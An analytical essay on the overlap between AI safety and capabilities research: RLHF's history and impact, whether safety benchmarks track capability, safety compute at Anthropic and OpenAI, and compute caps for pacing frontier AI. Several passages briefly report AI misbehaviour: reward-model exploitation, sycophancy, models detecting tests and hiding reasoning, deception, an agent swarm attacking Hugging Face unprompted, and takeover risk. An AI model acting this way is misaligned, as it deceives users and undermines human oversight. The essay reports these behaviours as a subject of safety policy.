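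If the reward model gives clip A a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit people's actual choices.

The main advance was to make training a system on human judgments practical. People judged less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They had to keep judging during training, because the system could otherwise exploit errors in the reward model.

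Extending reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language depended on capability research. Paul Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that a 2017 prototype built on LSTMs didn't look promising enough to scale up. His colleagues at OpenAI finished their first RLHF project on language models in 2019, after Google's researchers had developed the Transformer.

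*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers, mostly to prompts from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 on the examples, then against a reward model based on the rankings. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

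A small model that customers prefer to one over 100 times its size is very valuable to a company that pays for inference. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF also took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

The safety gains were mixed. When a task required InstructGPT to rely only on a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no less without that instruction, and much more when told to be toxic. It showed no clear improvement on bias, and it followed harmful instructions in most cases.

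RLHF initially lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard tests, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They removed most of it by mixing some of the original pre-training data into the RLHF training. They also warned that labs may not adopt methods with a high tax. The safety methods that spread most easily are therefore likely to be those that have a low tax and also improve the product, and these are the hardest to classify as safety or capabilities research.

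### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, according to a Reuters report quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One critic there argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic also thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

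Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, thought the chat format and easy access mattered more, along with how little the public knew about progress since GPT-3. He expected that training on good example dialogues, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect. The closest test compared two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT. One had learned from highly rated answers, and its successor also used a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. The two models may also have had different pre-training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

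The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than they first seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. The critic thought this money would speed up progress three to five times as much as other AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks.

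It also matters whether the effect was a single jump or a lasting change of pace. A ten-week jump in 2022 would have removed ten weeks from a period when models were weak and, Christiano thinks, safety research was least effective. A race that made progress 5% faster would complete a decade's progress about 25 weeks early, and would also shorten the final stage, when researchers could study the most dangerous systems. Google merged its AI teams five months after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the race was real but doesn't show how much of it RLHF caused.

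On the benefit side, Christiano argues that researchers had to build a basic solution before they could study how it fails. More ambitious proposals use the same parts. One such proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. ChatGPT also alerted people to the risks of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that its release led him to devote his life to reducing those risks.

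Christiano also argued that other people would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. A commenter replied that its safety benefits would then have arrived anyway too. Christiano answered that getting the benefits sooner still matters, which is true, but it also matters if the harm comes sooner.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Labs often support claims about safety with benchmark scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how far these scores reflect a model's general ability. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

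Researchers gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated the weighted combination of scores that best separated the models. This single capability score captured 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

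| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get past safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
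| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA was at least as strongly correlated with general ability as a typical capability test. More capable models had more ethical knowledge but were also more sycophantic, so that knowledge did not ensure good behaviour.

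Whether a safety measure also tracks capabilities can depend on its formula. Two common measures assess calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score also rewards accuracy itself, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. The other measure leaves accuracy out and had a correlation of 20%. A lab could therefore train a more accurate model and report its better Brier score as progress on calibration.

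Ren and colleagues infer that ordinary progress will probably improve a property that correlates highly with capabilities, so safety researchers may do more good working on something else, even if the property is important. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The result for WMDP is true almost by definition, because the benchmark counts correct answers about dangerous subjects as unsafe.

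Comparing released models can also hide an advance that every lab has adopted. On MT-Bench, people's preferences closely followed capability, yet in earlier tests people had preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Both results make sense if RLHF or similar training had become standard by the time of MT-Bench, which would leave capability as the main difference between chat models.

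Newer work partly supports the distinction between safety and capability. Kutasov and colleagues changed only a model's training data, and the model took harmful actions far less often. General ability can't easily explain that improvement. AI agents have also reduced sycophancy in small open models, so greater capability need not make sycophancy worse if someone works on the problem. But a capable model could score well on a behavioural benchmark just because it detects that it is being tested, so labs now need to check for test detection as well as for correlation with capability.

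### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic has long used the connection between safety and capability to justify building frontier models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious dangers may appear only in models near human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside the company, warns that a failed pre-training run or a missed technical shift would also damage Anthropic's safety work. By this reasoning, almost any capability project at a safety-minded lab supports safety, so the argument sets no clear limit.

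In a later text, quoted in an online comment by kouteiheika, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier. This argument is about who should lead, so it would apply even if researchers could do all their safety work on small models.

In autumn 2026 the writer Scott Alexander defended a more detailed version in a post against "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). According to Vitalik Buterin's summary in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), safety-minded companies would widen their lead, pause together just before AI became very dangerous, and use the lead to make one system as safe as possible. They would release it just before less careful companies caught up. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says he would prefer a pause that everyone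 agreed to, including governments.

Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that labs have an economic reason to want a lead, because monitoring and delays are expensive and a lab with competitors close behind can't afford them. An AI company sponsored the post, although Decker says the views are independent.

On 8 October 2026 Bengio called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks their work isn't slowing the race enough and that no company or country is ready to build advanced AI safely. He wants researchers to join groups like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute every two days in the third quarter of 2026. If the worst dangers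 appear only in the strongest models, LawZero would need much more money, or access to companies' models, to study them. Bengio says it has a plan to raise billions.

Other critics object to the reasoning behind the race. Buterin points out that any company can believe it is the responsible one, and if they all act on that belief, they all accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. If so, a lab may use its lead to stay ahead instead of doing the safety work that was supposed to justify the lead.

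Benton reports that safety staff who stay often fear that less conscientious people would replace them. They also learn things outsiders can't. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, write that people in such jobs see risks before anyone else. They add that they relied on outside experts to work out what to do. Their dismissal shows that a company can end a researcher's access at any time.

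Much safety research doesn't need the newest model. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used small and mid-sized models, and researchers outside the labs can study open-weight ones. But some problems, such as hidden reasoning and models recognizing that they are being tested, are most serious in the strongest models. Frontier access is therefore easier to justify for checking whether a method still works on those models than for inventing one. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can do some of this checking, within limits the company sets.

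A lab can also study a frontier model without training a stronger one. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a lab stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else pauses. Irving would let the lab define the pause itself. This would be hard to do well, because the RLHF training behind InstructGPT made an existing model much more useful without making it larger. The need for revenue would also limit how long a company like Anthropic could pause, since its sales depend on a steady supply of new models.

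### A test for mixed projects

To judge a project, a lab needs to estimate how much it reduces risk, how much risk it adds by speeding up capabilities, and how much of each effect would have happened anyway:

net benefit = (1 − *p*) × risk reduced − (1 − *q*) × risk added

Suppose a project's safety benefit would reduce risk by 10 units and its capability gain would add 8. *p* is the chance that others would have produced the safety benefit about as soon, and *q* is the same chance for the capability gain. If *p* and *q* are both 90%, the project's net benefit is only 0.2 units. If *p* is 50% and *q* is 90%, the net benefit is 4.2. If *p* is 90% and *q* is 50%, the project does net harm of 3 units. "Someone would have done it anyway" is therefore a good defence only when it applies more to the capability gain than to the safety benefit.

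Whether RLHF passes the test depends on the stage of the work. The 2017 work addressed a real safety problem, and Christiano says most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before then thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, which suggests a low *p*. He guesses that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. On those estimates, the early research passes. The case for InstructGPT is much less clear, because its safety gains were mixed, its commercial value was high, and competitors had an obvious reason to develop something similar. A lab that counted the whole programme as safety research would overstate its safety effort.

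Adding a sycophancy test to OpenAI's release checks before April 2025 would have been a clearer case. Ren and colleagues had found that sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so OpenAI could not expect scale to fix it. The test would have added little risk because it would have measured the model's behaviour without teaching it new skills. OpenAI had no such test when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, which suggests that commercial pressure alone had not been enough to produce one. Once users complained, OpenAI had a business reason to build the test, so a safety team would have added less by proposing it then.

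A lab can estimate a training method's direct effects on safety and capabilities by training the same model with and without it, then comparing both versions on safety tests and general benchmarks. Whether the work would have happened anyway is harder to measure, but an earlier request from a product team is a useful clue.

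## How much research compute goes to safety, and where could more come from?

About 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate because it leaves out projects that also make models more capable. To give safety a larger share, a lab has to take compute from capabilities research or from customers. A model by the economist Li Gan suggests that which source would be the smaller sacrifice depends mainly on how large capabilities research already is and how much of its compute customers could eventually use. A detailed proposal from November 2026 would take compute from capabilities research but give most of it to customers.

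### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published the figure on 17 September in a set of measurements that other frontier labs could copy. It chose to track compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

The snapshot covers 13 to 20 July. It excludes a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers (programs that check for misuse) and work that advances both safety and capabilities. If another 10% of research compute went to such dual-purpose work, safety's share would be 6% under Anthropic's rule and 16% if all of that work were counted. Because the snapshot covers only one week, a large training run that week would have lowered the share without any change in the amount of safety work.

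A project's use of compute is a poor guide to its importance. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, IT之家 reports. For example, Claude agents used only about $18,000 of compute to study how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. But the 6% of Anthropic's research compute that goes to safety is still worth a lot of money. The company's compute spending reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter, according to You. If two-thirds of that was for research, safety's share was worth about $1.6 billion a year.

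News reports disagree about a second figure in the disclosure, 12%. EconoTimes takes it to mean that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute. IT之家 takes it to mean that safety work used 12% of the compute for AI-driven research, which would be twice safety's share of all research compute. IT之家's report is longer and appeared within a day of the disclosure, so its reading may be more reliable. If so, Anthropic devotes a larger share of its AI-driven research to safety than its overall compute figures suggest.

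Anthropic describes these measurements as prototypes. Comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators see the data behind its figures.

### OpenAI's 20%

The 20% of compute that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023 isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's share, which is less than a third as large. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by that July. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company grew, and it was growing quickly.

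Suppose OpenAI had given the team 20% of its July 2023 chips to use continuously for four years. If its total compute then tripled each year, as its spending has, the team's share would have fallen to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. These shares would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. A promise of 20% of current research compute, measured every quarter, would have kept up with the company's growth.

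According to Kahn's sources, the team didn't get even this smaller amount. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that some of the remaining members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee to advise on important decisions, but such a committee does not replace a team that runs experiments.

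Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, told Goldman that about 16 people were still working on the safety of future, much more capable systems, down from about 30. This is one former employee's count and leaves out people who worked on the safety of current products. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

### Customers or capabilities research?

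*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that, at full speed, devotes 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers 18 months, from the first AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time, while limiting the services that customers lose and the delay to each new level of capability.

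In simplified form, the model rests on two relations:

pace of progress ∝ research ability of the current model × √(compute for capabilities research)

danger per month = (risk from running current models + risk from building stronger ones) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Because progress scales with the square root of compute, halving the share for capabilities research slows progress by about 29%. This delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, since the lab's total compute doubles every six months. Extra safety compute also has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of what safety researchers learn at the 5% share, such as lessons from models already in use, needs no dedicated compute. With diminishing returns on the other half, doubling safety's share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

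If the extra compute comes from serving customers, new models still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service. If it comes from capabilities research, safety researchers have longer to learn before each new level of capability, but people are also exposed for longer to the risks at each level, and customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's baseline, a unit of safety compute taken from capabilities research removes 25% more danger than a unit taken from customers.

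Gan assumes that capabilities research stops at the end of the period, so how much the delay hurts customers depends on what happens to the research chips afterwards. If customers can use the chips at once, ending the research a month earlier is very valuable to them. The delay hurts them much less if they can't, perhaps because the hardware is poorly suited to serving models. The table gives the danger removed per unit of lost service, where danger is the cumulative hazard *H* and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

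| Customers' share of compute after the period | If customers pay | If capabilities research pays | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all the freed chips) | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% (they can use none of them) | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capabilities research |

A lab gives up less by taking compute for safety from customers than from capabilities research if customers end up with more than 63.5% of compute. The reverse is true below that share.

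In the main calculation, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If the shares stay constant over that period, this lets safety receive 14.8% of compute instead of 5%, while customers receive 35.2% instead of 45%. The regulator can do better by giving safety more compute early, because knowledge gained early reduces danger for longer and customers' compute becomes more valuable as models improve.

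With this timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that cut capabilities research reduced the risk by less than one additional percentage point. At this budget, getting more compute into safety early matters far more than finding the ideal source for it.

### What the result depends on

Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and policy proposals for advanced AI. The results follow from that group's judgments, and Gan states that they are not estimates.

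The assumption about how much safety research achieves is probably the most important. Gan set it so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety work continuing, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This implies that each month of safety work at the 5% share reduces all later danger by about 8%. There is no established way to measure this rate. Gan assumed that the pause would reduce danger in the same proportion in the case with a 25% starting risk, so that case is not an independent check.

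The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date and that the danger ends after the 18 months. If methods stop working on later models, as some already have, early spending is worth less than the baseline implies. Gan tests versions that relax these assumptions.

Whether compute for safety is better taken from customers or from capabilities research depends on how much the lab already uses for capabilities research. When that share is large, cutting it by one percentage point causes little delay. Above about 64%, the lab loses less by cutting capabilities research, even if customers could use every chip the cut freed. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending was for something other than paying customers. If all of that were capabilities research, Anthropic would be above the threshold, but the figure also includes safety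 research and any other use that brings in no revenue. Gan also puts the most that paying customers could account for at 27% to 38%. At 38%, everything else would come to 62%, just below the threshold.

A larger safety effort also strengthens the case for taking compute from capabilities research, because each further cut to customers' share hurts them more. If customers had to give up 34.5% of services instead of 11.5%, taking the compute from capabilities research would do less harm, however many of the freed chips they could use. A modest increase in safety compute could therefore come from serving customers less, but a very large one should come at least partly from capabilities research.

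### Amodei's case for slowing down

Around the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

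Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up the development of the next AI since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. This fits Gan's point that the case for slowing capabilities research to give safety researchers time is stronger when they can learn more from existing models without extra compute.

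The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this coordination would face legal obstacles and need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

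By November Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace the frontier more generally. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

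### Audits and a cap

Limits on the pace of progress must be based on something outsiders can measure. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. The AI Futures Project goes further and proposes audited disclosures and a cap on capabilities research.

Under the plan that Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out, a company would:

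1. Log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and how many chip-hours it used.
2. Convert different chips to a common unit, estimate how much capacity was idle, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.
3. Publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
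4. Have an independent auditor verify the result.

The company would at first publish the figures in the safety framework it files under SB 53, a California law. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to a channel with stronger penalties for false reporting, such as financial accounts.

Two versions of a company's disclosure illustrate the plan. In the table, capabilities research includes a small amount of customer use that the company also trains on.

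| Use of compute | No cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The "no cap" column agrees well with Anthropic's snapshot, since 4% of all compute is about 6% of research compute. Under the cap, safety and other research would rise to more than a third of research compute. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. But the plan is mainly a way to slow capabilities down, since customers would receive 32 of the 46 percentage points that capabilities research gave up, and safety and other research would receive only 7.

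Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of the proposal, estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Gan's equation gives a similar answer. If the 18-month period began with capabilities research at 66% of compute, a cut to 15% would delay its end by about nine months. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Gan took much of the calibration from the AI Futures Project. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

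A simpler policy would delay large training runs and leave other research alone. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, objects that researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay. When the regulator approved the next run, the lab could use all these methods at once and make a sudden jump in capabilities. Other developers might also obtain the methods before then. A cap on all capabilities research avoids most of this problem because it also slows the experiments that produce new methods.

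### What would count as capabilities research?

A cap works only if auditors can separate capabilities work from other work, but much of the best safety research also improves products. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that no definition can identify exactly which work will improve capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than exempt real capabilities research from the cap. Dean and Larsen similarly count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

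This rule is easier to enforce, but a method like reinforcement learning from human feedback would have to share the capped compute with projects that have no safety benefit. A lab might drop it in favour of safety work that counts as separate but achieves less. The harm would be limited for small projects, because Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little compute as negligible. It would be greatest for research that must train large models to test whether a safety method still works on them.

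Uncertainty about such overlaps between safety and capabilities research also makes it harder to choose a rule in advance for dividing compute. In Gan's tests, fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works makes outcomes only slightly worse, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

### Competitors at home and abroad

A single lab that moved compute out of capabilities research would risk falling behind. Anthropic's revenue depends on a steady supply of new models, so extra capacity for customers would not protect its sales for long if rivals kept releasing better ones. Taking compute from customers instead would avoid delaying new models, but the lab would lose revenue immediately, and the customers could go elsewhere. Gan's model leaves out both losses because it has no prices and only one lab. A rule that applied to all frontier companies would reduce both.

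Companies could also use such rules for their own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. When Amodei published the first essay, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares, so a slowdown might have helped it keep its lead. That is a good reason for governments to set the limits and for auditors to be independent of the companies, but it does not show that the limits are a bad idea. Amodei also asks for legislation.

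Slowing only American labs could let Chinese labs catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that China would slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The evidence on distillation supports part of this reply, but Chinese labs also do their own research. They are close enough behind that a one-year delay at American labs could erase the American lead if Chinese labs slowed only a little.

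Gan allows delays of up to 12 months, assuming that a rival needs about a year to catch up, but most of the measured lags are shorter. In the two cases in the table, the rules Gan reports delay milestones by at most 5.5 months, but even that could be too long for a lab with a four-month lead. Rules that take compute only from customers avoid this problem because they don't change any release dates.

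### Benefits that arrive later

Slower progress also delays any benefits from the next models. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, a one-year delay would lead to many deaths that could have been prevented. He still favours slowing down because he thinks a year or two of safety work could prevent a much larger loss.

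Others doubt that the danger justifies the tradeoff. In 2024, according to Goldman, researchers including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered fears that AI threatens humanity overhyped. They said that human-level AI was decades away, and that AI could help with climate change and future pandemics. Rapid progress since then has made that timeline much harder to defend, but the lost benefits would be real whenever human-level AI arrives.

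The AI Futures Project's plan would reduce the loss by giving customers more than twice as much compute, so more people could use existing models for medicine and science. This would help most where current models are good enough but there isn't enough compute to meet demand, and would do little for a disease that only a stronger model could help cure.

In Gan's baseline, customers lose about 2.1 months' worth of average service over the 18 months. That figure comes from an index of how much compute customers receive and how good the models are. The index weights compute for drug research and casual conversation equally, so the real loss would depend heavily on which customers received less compute.
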